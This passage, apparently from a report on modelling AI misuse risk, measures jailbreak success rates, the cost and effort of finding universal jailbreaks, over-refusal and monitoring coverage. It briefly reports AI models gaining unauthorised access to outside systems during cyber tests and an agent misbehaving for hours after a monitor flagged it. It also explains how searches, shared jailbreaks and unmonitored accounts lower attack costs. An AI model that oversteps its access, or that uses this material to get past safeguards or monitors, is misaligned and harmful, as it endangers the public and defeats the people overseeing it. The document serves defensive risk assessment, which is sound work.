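|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | under 1% |

Halving the chance that each attempt gets past a model's refusals halves the risk from someone who tries once, but barely reduces the risk from someone who tries 10,000 times. How much a better safeguard reduces risk therefore depends on how many times the attacker tries, much as the protection from larger roof nails depends on the wind speed.

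Current models fail under attack often enough to matter in risk models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests for help with chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second.

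But attempts often aren't independent. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 jailbreaks once each and one works, a success rate of 0.1%. Each jailbreak may have had a 0.1% chance of working, in which case the formula applies and repeating any of them raises an attacker's chance of success. Or one jailbreak may always work while the other 999 never do. Then an attacker who repeats one of the 999 will never succeed, but an attacker who has read about the working jailbreak will succeed on the first try. Goel and colleagues found something close to this with the image-reading models, where one tactic worked every time on one model and never on another.

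Attackers can also learn from a refusal what to change, so the tenth try may have a better chance than the first. Once they have a universal jailbreak, nearly every later request succeeds. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation on 15 models. Spreading the attack over a conversation raised the success rate from 2.7% to 24.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It lowered the rate by 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite, so there is no standard factor for converting one rate into the other. Account bans limit the number of tries, since an attacker who planned 1,000 may lose the account after 20 suspicious messages.

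Averaging over jailbreaks can also mislead because attackers don't pick jailbreaks at random. In the MLCommons results, two tactics did much of the damage and the weakest did almost none, yet all counted equally. In a hypothetical test where nine jailbreaks each succeed 2% of the time and a tenth succeeds 80% of the time, the average is 9.8%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth can succeed 80% of the time. Adding more weak jailbreaks to the test would lower the average success rate without making the model safer.

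### Whether the answer is any use

Getting a model to comply may not help an attacker, because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence for this. In 2024 the developers of StrongREJECT, a method for scoring jailbroken answers, found that many published jailbreaks produced answers that complied in form but were less specific and convincing than the model's usual answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues defined this loss, the jailbreak tax, as the relative drop in usefulness between the same model without safeguards and the jailbroken model. They tested eight jailbreaks on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions. The tax ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the jailbreak.

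Based on those results, a modeller might have discounted the harm from jailbroken models quite heavily. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise on five newer Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. They used five sets of harmless multiple-choice science questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a competent attacker would.

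More capable models lost less performance when jailbroken. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level questions, jailbreaks cut Haiku's accuracy from 64.6% to 39.1% but Opus's only from 92.4% to 87.3%. On all five benchmarks, the jailbroken Opus still beat Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model from the previous year, running without a jailbreak. So even if jailbreaking weakens a new model, an attacker may get better help from it than from an older model with no safeguards.

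Most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so how much they lower a model's score is less relevant. Most of those that did get past also lowered the score. One evaded the classifiers on 84% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests for two of the three models tested, but lowered the score by 10–14%. Some more complex ones evaded them on 52–92% of the requests but lowered the score by about a third. Only the strongest, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, combined high evasion with a small loss. It evaded the classifiers on 92–100% of the requests, depending on the model, and lowered the score of Opus 4.6 at its highest effort by about 2%.

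Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent built on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% for the same model on the question sets. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks to the agent rather crudely, and they think a better attacker might lose less performance. They also suggest, without having tested it, that small errors in reasoning compound over many steps, which is arithmetically plausible. Suppose a project needed ten answers in a row to be right, with no chance to check them. At Opus's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the chance of finishing would be 45% without a jailbreak and 26% with one, so a loss of under 6% per question would become a loss of 43% over the project.

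Zhu and colleagues recommend against any discount for lost quality unless someone has tested the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task. That seems right for question-and-answer help from the strongest models. For agents, the loss could be large enough to matter, but one rough experiment is not enough evidence to set a discount.

### The cost of refusing too much

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its answer rate on harmless requests about similar subjects, giving more weight to refusals. Including the answer rate prevents a model from getting a perfect score by refusing everything. A modeller should also want both numbers, because a company is likely to loosen a safeguard that annoys too many legitimate users, and the measured strength then no longer describes the product.

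Since a classifier can look stronger simply because its setting is stricter, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted theirs to flag about 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations, before comparing how well several of the designs resisted attack. They also measured how much real traffic each system refused:

| Anthropic classifier system | Serious jailbreaks found per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
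|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading request and answer together | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Better design lowered both the refusal rate and the jailbreak rate, so a low refusal rate is not in itself a sign of weak safeguards. The last step added some refusals, and its benefit is uncertain. The production version's rate of 5.1 jailbreaks per million queries comes from one jailbreak in about 198,000 queries, and the 8.9 comes from two in 226,000, which is far too few to establish a difference.

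The first published version of these classifiers refused 3,800 of every million requests (0.38%), while the production version refused 500 (0.05%). Anthropic measured the production figure on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It includes every request the classifiers flagged, even those they were right to stop, so the share of traffic they wrongly refused must be lower. It excludes refusals by the model itself.

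A low overall flag rate can still burden a small group of users heavily. If working biologists sent 1% of traffic and all the flagged requests were theirs, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean one in 20 of their requests was flagged. Cunningham and colleagues found that one component of their system, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### What a tester should record

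A modeller who later uses a test result first needs to know what was tested. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, because that is how a motivated attacker would use them. Its results therefore describe the whole system for closed models but only the model itself for open-weight ones. The record should give the model version, the date, the safeguards that were switched on and their settings, and the wrongful refusals at those settings.

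Counts are more useful than percentages. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,200 independent requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.25% at the 95% confidence level, so a perfect score on the MLCommons request set would not prove that a model meets the 0.1% standard for Excellent. The tester should also try each pairing of request and jailbreak several times and record the results for each pairing separately. Otherwise a modeller can't tell whether success depends on luck, in which case the retry formula applies, or on knowing the right jailbreak. It also helps to record how many tries the tester allowed, whether the attacker could learn from refusals, and whether the provider's usual bans were in force.

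MLCommons recommends checking the grader separately for each family of jailbreaks, since an average can hide a family that the grader consistently misjudges. Goel and colleagues ask for a log of every prompt and response, with the grader's version. A modeller who has the original responses can apply a different threshold years later. If the modeller also has an unsafeguarded model's responses to the same requests, they can estimate how much useful help got through. For each successful jailbreak, the tester could also record the capability gained, the scope and the ease of use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists these as the three properties in a grading scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

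Some of this record has to stay private. MLCommons describes its tactics only to the owners of the models it tested. A tester can do the same and still publish the counts for each family, the threshold and the grader's error rates.

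## Measuring what it costs to break a safeguard

Attackers who fail can try again, so they stop only when they succeed or run out of money, time or patience. A risk model therefore has to compare a safeguard's strength with its attackers' resources. Evasion cost allows this comparison because it is measured in the same units as those resources.

Suppose each attempt on a model has a 0.1% chance of success and costs five cents. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1,000 of them on average, which costs $50. The safeguard therefore looks weaker when measured by cost than by success rate. Halving the success rate doubles the expected cost to $100, even for an attacker so persistent that their chance of eventual success hardly changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure that falls between success rate and cost. It plots how often the model withstands every attack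 from someone allowed a given number of attempts, which shows how much extra attempts help an attacker but not how much they cost.

### Hours, dollars and calendar time

Testers report the effort needed to break a safeguard in several units, and converting between them requires assumptions. Expert hours count the working time of skilled people, which suits attacks that depend on insight. They mean little unless the reader knows how skilled the expert was, and they leave out the work that machines do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes government testers whose software sent thousands of automated prompts to a model before its safeguards failed. An hour of running such software costs more than an hour of typing prompts by hand.

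Dollar figures can in principle cover both wages and computing, but the published ones cover only the fees for using the model, so they suit attacks that a program can run by itself. Calendar time is the time from the start of the attempt to its success, including any wait for a new account after a ban. Seven hours of expert work might take one day, or a month if bans keep interrupting it. Calendar time matters most when the attacker has a deadline or the provider is actively fixing weaknesses.

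Developers sometimes report computing time instead. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, one measured part of the search took about 200,000. These totals measure the company's search effort, not the computing time an attacker would need to find a first jailbreak. The Astra search found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then took steps to block. OpenAI's testers could read the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which made finding jailbreaks easier than it would be for an outsider.

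### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for each of several unnamed models. In most of these comparisons, a jailbreak had to extract answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's team, gives some of the same figures.

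| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

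The 40-fold rise is the best-known of these results, but it compares the time to apply an existing jailbreak with the time to discover a new one. The older model took ten minutes because a publicly known attack worked on it, getting answers to 98% of the harmful requests. For the newer model, the team had to invent an attack, which worked on 89%. The ratio also rests on one test of each model, and luck affects how long a search takes. If search times vary as much as the gaps between random events, a measured ratio of 42 gives a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 800 for the true ratio. The safeguards almost certainly improved, but a modeller shouldn't use 40 in a calculation as a precise measurement.

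The gap between biological and other misuse is more useful to a modeller because it was measured on a single model. Companies have focused their safeguards on biology, partly by adding monitoring models that detect only that topic. The institute suggests that topics with fewer harmless uses are also easier to defend, since a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. A modifier based on the five-hour figure would badly overstate the protection against other kinds of misuse, so each domain needs its own modifier.

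Insurers who lack better information can use a house's year of construction to estimate its vulnerability, but AI modellers have no equally good proxy for safeguard strength. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so the score accounted for about a tenth of the variation). It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

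Newer figures suggest that some cyber safeguards now also take hours to break. The Decoder reports that the institute's team needed six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

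Davies calls the time his team takes "a pretty rough metric" and says attackers improve whenever defenders do. If the testers are improving, a time that stays at six hours may mean the safeguards are getting stronger. The testers also have advantages that a criminal lacks. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI switched off some enforcement and gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the private reasoning of its monitoring models. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

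### FAR.AI's automated search

An automated search is easier to repeat than an expert's work and tests every model the same way. In July 2026, FAR.AI used one to measure the cost of jailbreaking four models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. It uses 360 harmful requests, split evenly among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful aim.

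The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations, or variants, at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. Running all 1,500 on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in stages. In each domain, it first tried every variant on eight requests. If a variant worked on at least half, the team tried it on 24 different requests, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72 of the domain's requests. The team called a variant universal in that domain if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 (75%).

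Of the 1,000 random variants, 63 were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tester's 500, the counts were 385 on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Newer models did not always do better. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biological attacks, ten of which had been universal on Grok 4.3, but the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

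Three automated graders judged whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the expected harmful detail. An answer had to pass all three. To check the graders, five members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. These rates may slightly understate the graders' errors, because the team rechecked only the 84 answers where the graders and the human labels disagreed. But the errors mostly make models look safer than they are. If the missed successes were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely enough to count as universal.

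Timm and colleagues also sent every request to each model ten times without a jailbreak, and counted the request as answered if any of the ten replies passed the graders. Grok answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol look equally safe on plain requests, but the random search found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

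### The cost formula

The formula describes an attacker who works through the variants in random order and stops at the first one that proves reliable:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants searched × near-duplicate factor

The price per attempt is what the provider charges for one request and its answer, averaged over the test. Long answers and expensive models raise it.

The number of attempts per variant depends on how the attacker tests them. FAR.AI assumes a quick screen of eight requests, followed by a full test for any variant that works on at least four. A variant that works 75% of the time passes the screen 97% of the time, while one that works 10% of the time passes about once in 200. The full test needs 103 requests in all, the number required to tell a variant that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time, with 5% false alarms and 20%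 misses. If a share *s* of variants passes the screen, the average number of attempts is

8 + *s* × (103 − 8)

The number of variants an attacker searches depends on how common the good ones are. For each variant, the team multiplies the chance of passing the screen by the chance of passing the full test. It then divides the number of variants in the pool by the sum of these products. If the products for 1,000 variants add up to 10, the attacker searches 100 variants on average. The team discounts borderline variants before calculating the chance of passing the full test, so a variant that worked on exactly 75% of requests has only a little over a one-in-three chance of passing.

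The last factor raises the cost when the successful variants resemble one another. To measure the overlap between two variants, the team divides the number of building blocks they share by the number of distinct blocks across both, ignoring any block that every variant uses. Ten equally good jailbreaks with no overlap have a factor of 1. If each pair overlaps by half, the ten count as about 1.8 separate jailbreaks, and the factor is 5.5.

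This correction is debatable. If ten of 1,000 variants work, an attacker trying them in random order will need about 91 tries on average to find one, whether the ten are nearly identical or completely different. Similarity matters more after the attacker finds one, since a single fix may block all ten if they are alike. The correction may therefore overstate how hard it is to find a first jailbreak in this pool, though it could be a reasonable allowance for attackers who start with a different pool.

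Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt costs three cents and 10% of variants pass the screen. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per variant, which costs about 53 cents. Searching 100 variants costs $52.50, and doubling that to account for near-duplicates brings the total to $105. Giving every variant the full test without screening would cost $618.

These are Timm and colleagues' estimates for an attacker who uses the screen:

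| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The cost of breaking a safeguard depends heavily on the attacker's method. Without the screen, the median cost across the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. The order of the models stays the same in every version the team tried, but the ratios change. Gemini costs 2.4 times as much as Grok to break with the screen and 3.6 times as much without it. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any multiplier a modeller might derive.

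### Why Grok has several prices

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, gives $58 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5, and $24 for cyber alone. Both are below every estimate for Grok in the table because they measure a different quantity. The $58 is an average cost per jailbreak, calculated by dividing what the team spent on the random search of Grok by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. This implies a total of about $3,700.

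An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but it has to work in the right domain. The $58 average includes jailbreaks that work only on explosives, which are no use to someone planning a cyberattack. It also counts every minor variation on the same idea in full, whereas the estimates in the table apply the near-duplicate factor and discount borderline variants. The cyber figures show how much these adjustments matter, since they cover the same model and domain. The average is $24, while the expected cost of a first confirmed jailbreak is $206, more than eight times as much. The larger figure is closer to the one a risk model should use.

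The technical report doesn't support the announcement's further claim that the $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. The report counts a jailbreak as universal if it passes in any one of the five domains, and none passed in biology on Grok 4.5.

The biological results for Grok and Gemini probably reflect a separate filter. When the team sent plain biological requests, Grok's service blocked over 80% of them before the model produced anything, and Gemini's blocked at least 97%. Gemini's service blocked almost nothing in the other four domains. A partial filter may not be enough. Chemistry was the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok, even though its service blocked 39% of the plain chemical requests.

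The graders may account for some of the difference. They missed a third of the successful biological answers in the human check, more than in any other domain. If they missed answers evenly, a perfect biological jailbreak would score about 67% and usually fail to count as universal. The graders counted ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 as universal, so the misses can't have been spread that evenly, but they could still have missed some borderline jailbreaks.

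### When the search finds nothing

The entries marked ">" are censored estimates, which give only a lower bound because testing ended before anyone broke the safeguard. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They know each survivor lived at least as long as the trial, but not how much longer.

When none of FAR.AI's 1,000 random variants worked, up to about 0.3% of all variants could still work, at the 95% confidence level. If that share did work, an attacker would have to search 333 variants on average to find one. Timm and colleagues conclude, with 95% confidence, that if a universal jailbreak exists, finding it with their method would cost at least $14,200. That figure appears in all 12 censored cells and doesn't change when the attacker skips the screen, although the formula would give different costs in each case. It seems safest to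 treat $14,200 as a common upper limit on what the test could measure.

The bound supports the claim that this kind of search is much more expensive on Claude Fable 5 than on Grok 4.5, at least outside biology. The $14,200 figure is a minimum, so it would be a mistake to enter it in a risk model as the estimated cost. The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, or there may be no universal jailbreak to find. The bound also can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. If Anthropic made its safeguards ten times stronger, the table would look the same unless FAR.AI also extended the search.

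The bound is also on the average cost across attackers, and some will spend much less. In a random search, about one attacker in ten succeeds after spending a tenth of the average or less, which would be at most $1,420 if the average were exactly $14,200.

Censored estimates can also be expressed in hours. SC Media reports that a public bounty programme for Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular, simpler tasks, but no universal one. If every hour had the same chance of success, the average time to find a universal jailbreak would be at least 330 hours, again at 95% confidence. But hours aren't equally likely to succeed, because one expert with 1,000 hours can build on each partial success, while a hundred people who each spend ten hours may all give up at the same point.

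A finding of "none" also depends on what the tester counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A modeller needs the definition along with the bound, because otherwise the same model could count as broken in one dataset and unbroken in another.

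### What the dollar figure leaves out

FAR.AI's search uses only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the model's answers. The team excluded adaptive attacks because running them across so many variants and requests would have cost too much. This omission matters most for the strongest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found that most of the remaining weakness was to adaptive attacks.

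FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, but the UK AI Security Institute had developed one for cyber misuse in six hours. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, that is $1,200 of labour, less than a tenth of the bound FAR.AI gives for models it could not break. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI had updated the safeguards between the two tests and the institute's testers may have had special access. But it shows why a modeller shouldn't assume every attack is expensive because fixed attacks are. Automation may also replace some of that expert time with computing time. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

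The formula doesn't include the cost of skill either. On Grok, about one in 16 random variants was universal in some domain, compared with three in four of the variants the tester chose. On Gemini, the shares were one in 56 and almost one in two. Someone with that tester's knowledge would pay for far fewer attempts, but acquiring the knowledge might take years. The formula also assumes that the attacker gets FAR.AI's toolkit and graders for free. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without the toolkit, the figures indicate relative difficulty rather than an absolute price.

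FAR.AI's formula also has no term for action against an attacker's accounts, so it may understate the effort needed to attack a provider that acts quickly. OpenAI says that accounts which reach its risk thresholds may face a stricter version of the model, a suspension or a ban. An attacker who searches 333 variants with eight requests each sends about 2,700 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. If, hypothetically, the provider closed each account after 20 of these requests and each account took an hour to replace, the attacker would need more than 130 accounts, and replacing them would add over 130 hours to the search.

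The risk of arrest is harder to express in money. Some people who would spend $200 to break a safeguard would not send a single incriminating request from an account linked to their name, while others use stolen identities and aren't deterred by the risk.

FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were accurate, so the dollar figure doesn't account for the jailbreak tax. The team also tested only conversations, so its figures don't cover the cost of keeping an AI agent working on a harmful project for days.

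### One finder, many users

Each of these measurements describes the time or money needed to find a jailbreak or apply a known one, but a jailbreak is information that others can copy. If someone spends $14,200 finding one and shares it with 1,000 others, the cost is about $14 per person. The finder may also share it for free, and the attack behind the institute's ten-minute result was already public.

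Sharing also changes how a modeller should think about the number of attackers, because a safeguard that would stop each attacker working alone may fail against them as a group. Suppose 100 people search at random without duplicating each other's work, and the average cost of a discovery is $14,200. On average, the first success will come when each person has spent about $142. If that person publishes the result, the other 99 stop searching.

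Publishing a jailbreak also alerts the provider. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have blocked the well-known versions. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, works on a fix and retests. Someone who finds a valuable jailbreak therefore has a reason to keep it private or share it with only a few people.

How quickly the provider responds can matter as much as how hard the jailbreak was to find. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the attacker's project takes at least two weeks. Suppose each universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find. If the provider needs a month to notice and block one, a single jailbreak lasts for a whole two-week project. If the provider needs two days, the attacker has to find seven, which takes 49 hours, and each fix may make the next jailbreak harder to find. With an open-weight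 model, the provider can't block jailbreaks on copies that people have already downloaded.

A modeller therefore needs separate estimates of the effort required to find a jailbreak and to use one that somebody else has found, as well as an estimate of how long the jailbreak will keep working. FAR.AI's dollar figures and most of the institute's figures in hours measure the effort of finding a jailbreak. The ten-minute result is closer to the effort of using a known one, and it describes the typical attacker better than the seven-hour result does if the model's jailbreaks circulate freely.

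## Measuring how much use is monitored

A provider can ban an attacker or block a jailbreak only after noticing the misuse. Monitoring coverage, the share of a model's use watched by a system that can detect misuse and trigger a response, partly determines how often the provider notices. A modeller also needs to estimate the chance that the system detects a harmful request, the system's false alarm rate, and the time from detection to an effective response.

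Providers rarely publish all four numbers, and the counts they do publish are hard to interpret without the rest. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The rise could be due to better detection, more users, more abuse, or the same people returning under new names.

### Coverage, detection, false alarms and response time

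Monitoring can miss an incident either because it didn't cover the relevant transcript or because the detector failed to flag it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet by mistake. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had left out a set of transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth incident, dating from January, among them. A better detector would not have helped, because nobody had run the detector on those transcripts.

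Testers can estimate the detection rate by planting harmful requests in monitored traffic and counting the alerts. The result depends on how hard the planted requests are to spot, so a detection rate needs the same documentation as an attack success rate. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one retired monitor missed 0.2% of sabotage attempts in a basic test and 23% in a harder one.

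False alarms matter because people have to check them. Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations a week, ten of which are harmful. It flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine. If the staff have time to check 50 alerts a week, picked at random, they will find a harmful conversation about once every two weeks. The monitor flags 90% of harmful conversations, but the staff find under 5% of them.

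Companies reduce this problem by checking in stages. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic first searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's routine monitoring of internal use filters out likely false positives and leaves about 50 cases a week for people to review.

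Response time should run until the harmful activity stops. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that misbehaved. OpenAI's system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. A modeller who recorded only the time until human review would miss most of the delay.

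The acceptable delay depends on how quickly the harm arrives. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month, a figure they call arbitrary, to act once its tests show risk rising towards an unacceptable level. In their example simulation, risk takes three months to reach that level after a universal jailbreak appears, so one month is fast enough.

### Where monitoring does not reach

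Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, often because they handle confidential medical or legal information. A classifier can still check each message as it passes, but nobody can later search the transcripts, as Anthropic did, or look for a dangerous project split across 50 harmless-looking questions. Classifiers could cover 100% of these customers' use while later review covers none of it, so a modeller needs a separate figure for each kind of monitoring.

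Third-party hosting creates a different gap in monitoring. Many customers reach a model through a cloud company instead of its developer, and the cloud company may hold both the usage records and the customer's account. The developer may then be unable to see a pattern of misuse or ban the person behind it. If both companies monitor, the modeller has to find out which kinds of misuse each one watches for, because each may assume the other is watching for a kind that neither covers.

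A company's own staff and contractors can also fall outside its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably much less likely than the public to want a biological weapon, so the added risk may have been small. But Anthropic took eleven months to notice, and any coverage figure it had calculated in that time would have been wrong. A modeller should prefer coverage figures measured from records of what the monitor processed to figures inferred from a company's policy.

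Even companies that monitor use may check only a sample. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's internal monitoring covers every transcript for some kinds of traffic but only 0.02%, or one in 5,000, for others. At the lower rate, if the sample is random, an agent would have to misbehave in about 3,500 transcripts before the sample had an even chance of including one of them. Sampling this sparse will almost always miss a single serious act, though it can reveal repeated misbehavior.

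Developers can't monitor downloaded copies of open-weight models. A closed model's coverage figure doesn't include these copies, but an attacker can switch to one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So even perfect monitoring of a closed model guards against cyber misuse only of the abilities that open models don't yet have, which amount to a few months of progress.

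### What 90% coverage achieves

How much a gap in monitoring matters depends on whether it leaves out whole accounts or scattered requests. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider monitors 90% of use, its system detects 30% of the harmful requests it monitors, and an attacker needs ten requests to finish a project. Assume also that one detection is enough to expose the attacker and, for now, that detections are independent of each other.

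If the gap consists of whole accounts, such as customers with no data retention, a tenth of attackers are never watched at all. The rest go unseen only if the monitor misses all ten requests. The share of attempts that nobody sees is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰ = 12.5%

If the gap instead falls at random on requests, perhaps because the provider checks a random 90% of them, every attacker faces the same 27% chance of detection on each request (0.9 × 0.3). The share unseen is then

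0.73¹⁰ = 4.3%

The same 90% coverage therefore lets through almost three times as many attempts when the gap follows accounts. The difference grows as the detector improves:

| Detection rate per request | Unseen, gap on whole accounts | Unseen, gap on random requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.4% | 38.9% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| 60% | 10.0% | 0.04% |

If 10% of accounts are entirely unmonitored, the unseen share can't fall below 10%, however good the detector is. Doubling the detection rate from 30% to 60% lowers the share from 12.5% to 10.0%. Cutting the unmonitored accounts to 5% lowers it to 7.7%, even with the original detector. Once a detector is reasonably good, a provider may gain more by extending it to the remaining accounts than by improving it.

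The 10% floor also assumes that attackers are spread across accounts like other users. They may seek out unmonitored accounts, and some will end up there without knowing it, because someone who loses an account on one service will carry on with another they still have. If 40% of attempts came from the unmonitored tenth of accounts, 41.7% would go unseen. If those accounts instead belonged to hospitals and law firms that the provider had vetted, they might produce only 2% of attempts, and 4.8% would go unseen. Coverage is 90% in both cases, so the modeller needs the share of harmful attempts that the provider covers, which is much harder to measure than the share of traffic.

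Detections may not be independent either. A monitor that misses an attacker's first request may miss the next nine for the same reason, especially if they concern the same subject. In the extreme case, the monitor detects 30% of attackers immediately and never detects the rest. If the monitoring gap covers whole accounts, the share of attackers who go unseen is then 73% instead of 12.5%. Testers can check for this by planting whole projects instead of single requests and counting how many the monitor catches at any point.

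A provider can also detect an attempt too late to stop it. Suppose the attacker makes one request a day and the provider takes a day and a half to act on an alert. Alerts on the last two requests come too late, so 15.2% of attempts finish instead of 12.5%. If the attacker makes all ten requests in an hour, every attempt finishes, even though the provider detects 87.5% of them.

### Testing bans and identity checks separately

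When a provider does act in time, it usually bans the account. Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of a ban as the time needed to get a new account. They test bans separately from other safeguards because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more.

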